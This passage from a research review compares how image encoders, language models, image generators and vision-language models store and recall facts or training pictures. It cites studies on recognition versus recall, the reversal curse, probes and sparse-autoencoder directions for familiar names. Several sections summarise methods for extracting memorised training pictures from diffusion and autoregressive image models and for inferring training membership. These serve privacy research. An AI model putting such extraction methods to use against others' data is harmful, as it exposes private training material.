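Li and colleagues provide better evidence, although they set out only to infer which pictures an encoder had trained on. They assumed that the original decoder was unavailable, as it usually is, and attached a substitute trained on other pictures. The combined network still reconstructed the encoder's training pictures with less error than new ones. The substitute had not been trained on any of these pictures, so the advantage must come from the encoder. Using the error alone, Li and colleagues could tell training pictures from new ones 68 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the encoder and the collection of pictures.

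Li and colleagues also tried Liu and colleagues' familiarity test on the same encoders. The test, which measures the similarity between embeddings of differently masked versions of a picture, was right only 50 to 51 percent of the time. So filling in the missing parts revealed memory that the familiarity test missed. On two of the three collections, old and new pictures also became easier to tell apart when more of the picture was hidden. With the smallest encoder on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 52 percent with a tenth of the patches hidden to 76 percent with nine tenths hidden. This may be because the reconstruction depends more on what the encoder stored about a picture when less of it is visible.

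A lower average error doesn't show that an encoder can draw the hidden swan, because it could come from slightly better colours or edges across the picture. Li and colleagues reduce the error to a single number, which they use to decide whether the picture was in the training set. Their encoders also trained for 500 passes on collections of small images. After 100 passes on CIFAR-10, the same test was right only 52 percent of the time.

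## Can language models recognize facts that they cannot recall?

Step 1 of the objection uses cued recall to test whether a language model has a fact. If models often recognize facts they fail to produce, that test is too strict for them, and applying it to image encoders would be unfair.

### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

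Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. They begin with the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and the model has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Four more test whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct questions, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

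Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

By the paper's definitions, a model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows it if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer). The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with it. In Gemma 3, a family of smaller models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion weights to 23 percent at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

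The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but as not known after one failure in four. A model that can say where Oasis first played but can't name the band from the venue therefore counts as not knowing the fact. The encoding questions also test cued recall, since the answer is not in the prompt, but their cue is much richer and resembles the text the model probably trained on. Similarly, people in Tulving and Thomson's work recalled COLD from the weak cue they had studied it with. So the main result is evidence of recall that depends on the cue, not of recognition without recall. It still shows that a wrong answer to an ordinary question is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

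A hundred words of context might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and by not letting models think on the encoding questions. The results suggest that they mostly succeeded. When allowed to think on the other questions, models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20 percent of those that were not encoded.

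Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns a fact in one order often fails to retrieve it in the other, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. In an example that *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats, a model learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more carefully, as a failure to predict A from B and the inverse relation R⁻¹ after training on a fact A R B. The relation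 has to be inverted because swapping only the names would make Tom Cruise the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

Models show a milder version of the reversal curse on WikiProfile. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse questions, and all but one of the other models also did worse in reverse. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions, and that the curse is a failure of recall.

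But a model can pass the multiple-choice version in a simpler way. The prompt lists "Oasis" beside three other bands. For each band, the model can retrieve where it first played and check whether this matches the Boardwalk, using the link it has learned from band to venue without needing one from venue to band. This process is the checking stage in the two-stage account of human recall.

Experiments with controlled training make this explanation more plausible. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but held back the reverse order for some facts. Models trained in the standard way, to predict the next token, scored close to 0 percent on the held-back reversals. Training models to fill in masked words raised accuracy on facts about invented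 celebrities to 45 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4 percent for BERT, an older type of model. However, accuracy went back to zero when the training never masked the name that the reverse question asked for.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The vectors were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that training on both orders largely removed the difference in accuracy. GPT-5's 74 percent on reverse questions may therefore be due in large part to web pages that state the same facts in the opposite order. Success in multiple choice doesn't show that a model can recall Oasis when given the Boardwalk, but it is good evidence that the model has stored something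 connecting the two.

### Learning to verify before learning to answer

Researchers can rarely tell how often a model saw a real fact in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts that no model could have known beforehand, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The models then answered open questions, such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", and separately verified whether proposed answers were right. Guessing would give 50 percent on verification and almost nothing on the open questions.

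In every model, verification improved before generation, and for part of training a model could verify answers well above chance while producing hardly any of them itself. More training usually closed this generation-verification gap, although one of the smallest models, Phi-4 Mini, never fully closed it. The order makes sense because a yes-or-no judgment requires much less information than a name. A model can therefore pass a recognition test before it has learned enough to pass a recall test, so the gap doesn't always come from trouble retrieving complete facts.

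When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. Their accuracy at verifying those answers declined more gradually and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. This resembles the way people who can no longer recall a name may still recognize it when they hear it.

In a third experiment, they replaced the answer to a fact with a new one in all its training sentences and continued training. The models switched to the new answer when asked an open question, but in verification they accepted both the old and new answers. A familiarity signal would produce this result, because both answers have appeared with the same subject and the signal doesn't indicate which is current. But the training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and some of the relations allow more than one answer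 (a disease can have two cures), so accepting both isn't necessarily a mistake.

Song charts provide a similar test with real facts, because the answer changes every week. Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held that rank a week earlier or later. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for about 50 percent of basketball games from around 2013. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

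### Answers that only seem to be lost

The gap can also appear after fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (August 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the model's scores on MedMCQA and other tests.

| Test | Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
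| MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 58.14 | 59.43 |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects | Multiple choice | 64.82 | 65.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 44.17 | 42.65 |
| TriviaQA | Open | 65.03 | 43.95 |
| PopQA | Open | 19.30 | 11.60 |

These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also asked a set of TriviaQA questions in both open and multiple-choice formats. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

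Most of the 21-point drop on TriviaQA came from the form of the model's answers, so it greatly overstates how much the model lost the ability to recall answers it could still recognize. TriviaQA counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3 percent of them, the problem was the answer's format or length, though some other answers were wrong. With four example questions and answers in the prompt, the model got 90 percent of the 300 right. The medical training had taught it to choose an option and explain the choice, which probably explains why its scores fell on short-answer questions but held up on multiple choice.

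### Facts that a probe can find

Comparing candidate answers from inside the model avoids the problem of format. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For each question, they form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

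The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its internal vectors. Gekhman and colleagues call it hidden knowledge when the probe gives a clearly higher K than every output-based method.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The question had two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B assigned the highest probability to "BMW". Its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly, so K = 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

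Gekhman and colleagues ran this test with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best output-based method, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

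The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned who builds the B58 and supplied the answer itself, as probes on image encoders may do. It also learned mainly from correct answers that the model gave readily, which should have made it less likely to favour an answer that the model almost never gives. Ranking answers is also a harder test than judging them one at a time, because a model might reject a wrong answer out of uncertainty, without having any information about the right one.

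In these cases, a language model is much like an image encoder. Its vectors contain information about the particular item, but researchers need an added readout to find it because the model's own output doesn't show it. They also have to include the right answer among the probe's candidates, so the probe shows recognition and not recall. Gemma probably has something stored about the bus, even though its output layer prefers BMW.

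### Familiar names

Language models also have a simpler signal that a name is familiar. To find it, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal vectors into parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates a vector x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed vector and each a is the strength of one direction. The dictionary contains many more directions than x has numbers, but training penalizes the autoencoder for using many at once:

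loss = (distance between x and its approximation)² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths),

where λ sets how severe the penalty is. Most strengths are therefore zero for any given x, and researchers can often work out what an active direction represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, using the vector at the name's last token. To find a general signal for known names, they chose the direction whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They found one for unknown names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

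One of the resulting directions responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The separation was clearest in the middle layers.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model by adding a multiple of one direction to its vectors. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, far more than it normally did, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These interventions were strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the one it modified, and their effects were weaker in larger models. But removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often, so the model seems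 to use this direction in normal operation.

The directions also affected the attention heads that carry attributes from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, while adding the known-name direction increased it. The familiarity signal thus appears to help control recall without containing the recalled attributes.

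*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* shows that language models can be much better at recognizing names than at recalling facts about them. Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. It also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, so the signal did not depend on invented names looking odd. The ability to answer questions about 42 famous athletes grew much more slowly with model size.

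| Weights | Athletes answered fully correctly | Correct under more lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The grading required all five answers to be correct and sometimes penalized answers that had been cut short, so the score of zero understates recall. Even so, the smallest model clearly shows familiarity without much recall.

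Familiarity can also be mistaken. In *When the Text Is Silent*, a 2026 study of how models label text, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14 to 20 percent of made-up names as those of specific people. A model's claims may not match its internal signal, but the error resembles that of people who study a list with words like "sugar" and "sour" and later remember "sweet", which wasn't on it.

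A name can be familiar to a model that can recall only some of the facts about it. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute but failed to recall at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 names. They trained linear probes to predict whether the model would recall a particular fact, using the end of the prompt, before the model answered. The probes were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a baseline. However, the study could count a fact as recalled if the right tokens were among the model's 500 most probable, so many of the facts counted as recalled might never appear in an answer.

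Researchers disagree about how much the familiarity signal controls behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated real from invented names in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Ferrando and colleagues had also steered. But strengthening a sparse-autoencoder direction for unrecognized names by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. The direction that best produced refusals was nearly at right angles to those that detected invented names. The results may conflict because Galeone and colleagues took their sparse-autoencoder direction from layer 22, which is too late to affect the most important attribute-moving heads that Ferrando and colleagues found, in layers 18 and 20.

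### Is multiple choice the same as recognizing an image?

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so a model can sometimes find it by elimination or by judging which option fits best. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with definitions. When asked for the word for a policy of managing international relations without input from other countries, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" from four options every time. Across six models, for every English word that a model neither produced nor recognized, there were about 11 that it recognized but never produced.

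Xia and colleagues then replaced the right word with a wrong one that partly fitted the definition. The models chose this decoy 28 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the right word was available, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. That difference can't be attributed entirely to memory for the word, because the right word also fits the definition better than the decoy.

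Instead of offering options, the researchers gave the models the first letter of the missing word. For English words, this raised the success rate from 11.2 percent on an ordinary second try to 61.6 percent, while a wrong letter lowered it to 4.8 percent. The models had evidently stored many of the words they had failed to produce, though they may have searched for a word that fitted both the letter and the definition rather than retrieving it directly. The result doesn't extend to facts in general. When Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 items that were not about vocabulary, including arithmetic, the extra cue recovered only 2 percent.

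Recognizing a training image, by contrast, requires only familiarity. In a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk, all four bands may be equally familiar, so the language model needs something that connects one of them to the club. If it answers correctly and couldn't have done so by elimination or inference, that is evidence that it has stored an attribute. The closest equivalent for an image encoder would be the test with the swan and the goose, which has not been tried.

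The signal for familiar names is more like recognizing a training image. The smallest Bielik model shows why we cannot infer stored attributes from that signal alone, so step 3 of the objection applies to language models as much as to encoders.

Step 1 needs to be weaker. Producing the object is good evidence that a language model has stored a fact, but failing to produce it does not show that the fact is absent. Likewise, an encoder may have stored an attribute that it cannot state. Showing that either model has stored the information takes separate evidence, such as the probe's ranking in the Volvo bus example or, for an encoder, the déjà vu test.

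## Is recall missing because the model is visual, or because it has no decoder?

Step 4 of the objection infers what an encoder has stored from what it fails to produce. Two kinds of model help check whether encoders fail for some other reason. Image generators are visual models that can produce an output, so they show whether being visual rules out cued recall. Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, so they show what the encoder can do once it has a way to answer.

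### Reproducing a picture from its caption

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the software mixes a picture x with random noise ε,

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy picture and has to predict ε. To generate a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and has the network remove a little of it at a time. Text-to-image models also receive a caption, which steers the result.

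A caption can therefore serve as a cue for the picture that accompanied it in training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion, a model with 890 million weights trained on 160 million pictures. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorized picture and checked the training data. By a strict measure of pixel distance, the model had reproduced 94 training pictures almost unchanged, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

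The name "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, produced a near-copy of one particular portrait of her. General knowledge of her face could explain a portrait, but not such a close match to that one. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues did not count a recognizable picture of Barack Obama that matched no training picture.

Stable Diffusion produced only about one memorized picture for every 3,200 captions, and most of those pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. But repetition isn't always necessary. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that had appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures.

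Nasr and colleagues also used part of a picture as the cue. They hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had small diffusion models fill it in 5,000 times per picture. They picked the ten most promising attempts without looking at the hidden half. These attempts were much closer to the original if the model had trained on the picture. Most demonstrations of masked autoencoders lack this control.

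### Continuing a picture from its first tokens

Image autoregressive models work more like language models. A separate network turns each picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, a transformer learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, and a decoder turns the sequence back into pixels. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models the beginning of a training sequence and checked whether they produced the rest, a method previously used to extract text from language models.

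Trying to regenerate every picture in ImageNet would have taken too long, so they first passed each complete training picture through the model once and kept the five in each category whose tokens it predicted best. This left 5,000 candidates per model. They then gave the model only the first tokens of each candidate, had it generate the rest, and counted the results that were nearly identical to the original. The same method never reproduced a picture from outside the training set, so the copies must have come from memory.

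The table compares these counts with results from a separate recognition test, which classified complete pictures by whether they had been in the training set. The middle column gives the share of training pictures the test identified at a rate of one false alarm per 100 new pictures.

| Model | Training pictures recognized | Training pictures reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 94.57% | 698 |
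| RAR-XXL | 49.80% | 36 |
| MAR-H | 3.40% | 5 |

The 698 pictures from VAR-d30, which has 2.1 billion weights, are the most impressive result, but the cue already gave the model the general layout. VAR builds a picture from coarse to fine, so its first tokens describe a very rough version of the whole picture, and the model had to recall only the details. RAR-XXL generates one token at a time, so its 36 pictures are a closer match to recalling a whole from a part.

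Even with a decoder, these models recognize far more training pictures than they reproduce. VAR-d30 reproduced 14 percent of the 5,000 most promising candidates, while the recognition test identified almost 95 percent of a sample of ordinary training pictures. The counts of reproduced pictures are lower limits, since other candidates or longer cues might have produced more copies. Requiring a near-copy is also a demanding standard, because a model could remember that a picture contained a swan without being able to redraw it. But the difference is so large that a decoder evidently doesn't make every recognizable picture recallable.

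The diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference between recall and recognition. Nasr and colleagues had 16 of them generate about a million pictures without a cue, as in free recall, and found copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5 percent of the collection. A recognition test on similar models identified about 70 percent of training pictures, with one false alarm per 100 pictures the models had not been trained on.

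More training can turn a slight effect of this kind into reproduction. In *GenAI Confessions* (2025), Bohacek and Farid fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 100 photographs of street scenes. They then gave the model a photograph and its caption, and varied how much the photograph influenced the output. After 100 training steps, the output resembled the input photograph more closely if that photograph was from the training set than if it was similar but new. The difference was clearest when the photograph had little or no influence. After 1,000 steps, the model produced something close to the training photograph at almost any setting, even from the caption alone.

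### Recalling a random border

The two halves of a picture are usually related, so researchers need a second model to estimate how much of a missing half could be guessed from the other. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) made guessing useless by putting a grey border in a randomly chosen shade around each training picture. After training, they gave the model a picture without its border, along with the caption, and had it draw the border. They then compared the average shade of the drawn border with the correct shade.

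This resembles what psychologists call a paired-associate test, like the one in which people studied "ground" with COLD. Those words are weakly related, but a picture and a random shade are unrelated, so a model that reliably produces the right shade must have stored the pairing.

Kriplani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 5,000 bordered pictures. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they counted the shades that came within a given distance of the right one. The last column below shows the calculated result for blind guessing, assuming the shades were spread evenly over the scale and the test covered all 5,000 pictures. A guess would then land within 0.005 of the right shade about 1 percent of the time.

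| Allowed error | Borders counted as recalled | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,085 | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 557 | about 500 |
| 0.005 | 68 | about 50 |

By this calculation, the model recalled very few borders. When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or blurred the pictures, the count at the strictest setting fell from 68 to between 42 and 62, with an average of 51, which is what guessing would give. They conclude that the model had stored exact pixels and not the general content of the pictures. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the evidence consists of fewer than 20 borders above chance. The researchers also found that several methods of discouraging memorization hardly changed the counts, but this is weak evidence about the methods if most of the hits were lucky.

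The evidence is much better for repeated pictures. In another experiment, some pictures appeared two to five times in the training data, each time with a different random border. The model passed if it produced at least one of a picture's borders. At the strictest setting, it passed for 10 percent of pictures shown twice, 26 percent of those shown three times, 24 percent for four times and 36 percent for five. Guessing would give roughly 2 to 5 percent. The looser settings are uninformative. With five borders to match and an allowed error of 0.1, guessing would succeed about 67 percent of the time, and the model scored 68 percent. The figures are noisy, since more pictures shown three times passed with an allowed error of 0.05 than with 0.1. But the strict results are far enough above chance to show that a visual model can learn an arbitrary association and produce one half when given the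 other.

The method requires a model that can draw a border, so it can't test a pure encoder directly, but a version for encoders would be easy to design. One could train an encoder on bordered pictures, then give it crops without the border and see whether a linear probe could predict the border's shade. If one fitted the probe on some of the pictures and tested it on others, the probe couldn't supply the answer itself, because nothing in a cropped test picture hints at the shade.

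### What else separates a generator from an encoder

The generators show that being visual doesn't prevent cued recall. They are less helpful for deciding whether encoders lack only a decoder, because generators are also trained on a different task. A generator's loss falls when it predicts pixels or tokens correctly, so its training favours storing whatever it needs to redraw a picture. SimCLR's training discourages an encoder from keeping details that differ between views, so the encoder might be unable to redraw a picture even with a very good decoder.

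It is fairer to leave the encoder unchanged and attach an output module afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with their substitute decoder for masked autoencoders. Attaching a language model also lets researchers ask questions.

### Attaching a language model

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a small network called a connector or adapter, and a language model. The connector converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes these vectors along with the words of a question.

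In *LatentLens* (2026), Krojer, Nayak and colleagues trained only the connectors between three image encoders and three language models. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had learned from pictures with text. The third, DINOv2, is a pure encoder that had learned from pictures alone. The combinations with DINOv2 averaged 4.4 on a ten-point scale for the quality of picture descriptions, compared with 6.8 for the other two encoders. So a pure encoder's vectors contain enough information for a language model to describe a picture, though less well, once someone has trained a connector on captions. The encoder could not describe pictures on its own because it had no decoder.

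A description concerns what is visible, however. The model needs memory for facts when someone shows it a picture of the Eiffel Tower and asks when the tower opened. It has to identify the tower from the picture and then recall the year. Researchers in this area call the first step "entity recognition", but naming something from a picture is cued recall in the psychologists' sense, so "identification" is a less confusing word.

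### Losing facts between the name and the picture

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with the language models inside them. They built a pool of 15,000 questions about entities pictured on Wikipedia, such as which country a particular glacier is in. Each vision-language model received a picture of the entity, while its language model received the name. The researchers discarded any question whose entity the vision-language model couldn't identify, so misidentification could not explain a wrong answer. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions.

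Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture than their language models did with the name. The table shows some of the results. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o learned from text and pictures together and have no separate language model, so the first column shows their own results with the name.

| Model | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
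| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

With 1,000 questions, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, so the count of 11 may be slightly too high. The losses in the LLaVA models are far too large to be due to chance. These models join a trained encoder to a trained language model with comparatively little further training, while Qwen2.5-VL was trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of mixed material. A picture can therefore be as good a cue as a name, but attaching an encoder to a language model doesn't guarantee that it will be.

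Another possible explanation for the LLaVA results is that training LLaVA also changes the weights of its language model, which might have lost some facts or become worse at giving short answers. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, avoided this problem by testing the same vision-language model both ways. They kept a question only if the model could identify the entity and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also dropped questions that it could answer from a meaningless picture, such as random pixels, without the name.

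Averaged over seven models, accuracy was 84.7 percent when the question contained the name and the picture was meaningless, and 42.05 percent when the model had to identify the subject from the real picture alone. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the questions were chosen from those a model had answered correctly with the name. Also, one of the four question sets tested arithmetic with handwritten digits instead of facts. Still, forgetting during training can't explain the result, since the same weights produced the right answer when the name was present.

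With these models too, then, a failure to answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights.

### Does the entity arrive too late?

Venhoff and colleagues explain the failures with the standard account of factual recall, in which early MLPs add attributes to the vector at the end of the subject's name. When a picture replaces the name, the language model first has to identify the entity from many patch vectors. In LLaVA models, this seems to happen only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have added the attributes. Researchers call this a two-hop problem because the model has to complete one lookup before it can begin another, and it has a limited number of layers for both.

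To test the idea, they estimated which sublayers mattered for correct answers, using a faster approximation to activation patching. In the language models, these were early sublayers at the name and later ones at the end of the prompt. In the three LLaVA models, only the later group mattered when the input was a picture, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. Linear probes for 50 kinds of object gave a matching result, with low accuracy in the LLaVA models' early layers and high accuracy throughout the other two models.

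Next, they tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each one, they took 100 questions that it got wrong but its original language model got right. They recorded what the language model's early MLPs produced at the name and copied those outputs into the early layers of the vision-language model. This corrected 35 percent of the wrong answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16 percent. Back-patching, which feeds the vision-language model's own vectors from later layers into earlier ones, corrected 13 percent.

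The 35 percent shows that the outputs of early MLPs are an important part of what the LLaVA models lack. It is less clear that timing is the only problem. The researchers chose the position that most favoured the language model's answer and reported the best range of layers, and both choices raise the figure. If the only problem were that the entity is worked out too late, back-patching should work well, because it runs the early MLPs again with the entity already worked out. But it did no better than copying to random positions. The early MLPs may need the entity in the form that a written name would give it, and the vectors from later layers may not have that form.

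A finding by Krojer and colleagues would explain this. They compared the vectors for image patches with the same language model's vectors for words in some three million captions. With this method, 68 percent of patch vectors had an interpretable match, compared with 32 percent when the researchers used only the model's starting vectors for tokens. Patch vectors at the input and in the early layers most resembled word vectors from the middle layers (for example, layers 8 to 16). A picture may therefore enter the language model in a form that text reaches only after several layers of processing, so the early MLPs can do little with it.

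The two studies are compatible, but they suggest slightly different problems. Venhoff and colleagues took their probes' vectors from the words of the question, not from the image patches. Low accuracy in the early layers therefore shows that information about the object had not yet reached those words, though it might already have been present at the patches. The matches that Krojer and colleagues found are mostly for ordinary things, such as clocks on a tower. A model can represent a clock tower early on and still need many layers to identify which tower it is.

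Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence that early MLPs can supply facts about pictures, and that models still process pictures more slowly than names. They gave models a false statement about a building, a celebrity or an artwork, followed by its name or picture and a question. They used only entities the models could identify and facts the models knew. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the true answer from memory instead of the false one in the prompt for 2 percent of names and 83 percent of pictures. Most of the other models also relied on memory more often with pictures, but the difference varied greatly, and Gemma-3-27B showed little or none.

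When Paraselli and colleagues switched off MLPs at the picture's positions, five layers at a time, the models moved towards the false answer in the prompt. Switching off MLPs at a written name had much less effect. They conclude that the MLPs do retrieve stored facts from pictures in these models. Information from the false statement reaches a written name's position early enough to suppress retrieval, but it reaches a picture's positions before the model has identified the picture, and retrieval goes ahead. On this account, Gemma-3-12B identifies pictures early enough to use its MLPs but too late for the false statement to suppress retrieval.

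### Writing the name down first

If a model has trouble getting from a picture to the form that a name would have, writing the name before answering should help. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the models to describe the picture and identify the entity first. Pixtral-Large rose from 56 to 71 percent, close to the 72 percent its language model reached with a similar instruction. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28 to 37 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19 to 18 percent, which the researchers attribute to its less orderly answers.

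Newer models usually write out their thinking without being asked, which changes where they fail. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. Another language model read the wrong answers and judged that 76.3 percent of them came from misidentifying the entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models corrected 84.9 percent of those errors. In most of the wrong answers, then, the models could recall the fact but had misidentified the entity.

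This doesn't contradict the earlier studies. They excluded every question where the model had misidentified the entity, so they measured the loss that remains after identification, while Min and colleagues measured which step causes most errors overall. Thinking probably also reduces the remaining loss, because once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", it can recall the year from the name.

Identification depends on the cue. Min and colleagues took cases where a model had settled on the wrong entity and inserted a sentence into its thinking just before the mistake. A sentence describing a distinctive visual detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. The models had identified each of these entities correctly in at least one other attempt,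 so they had the necessary association but did not always retrieve it.

Large models still do worse with pictures than with names. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on encyclopedic questions fell by about 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the name, with the largest drop in GPT-5.2. But the models also had trouble identifying the pictured objects, so the drop doesn't measure fact recall alone.

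### Where the recalled fact is stored

A joined model that answers "1889" to a picture of the Eiffel Tower passes a test of cued recall with a visual cue. The experiments suggest that the language model stores the fact and that the encoder and connector supply the input that retrieves it, rather than that the encoder had stored the fact and needed only an output. The language model can give the year without a picture. Copying outputs from its MLPs repairs some of the failures, and switching off MLPs in the joined models weakens recall.

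A pure encoder such as DINOv2 almost certainly never learned the year the tower opened, because it was trained on pictures without captions and could have associated the tower with that year only if the year was visible in a photograph. It could still learn to place different photographs of the tower close together. This helps identify the tower, much as an entity cell in a language model responds to a name without containing the facts about it.

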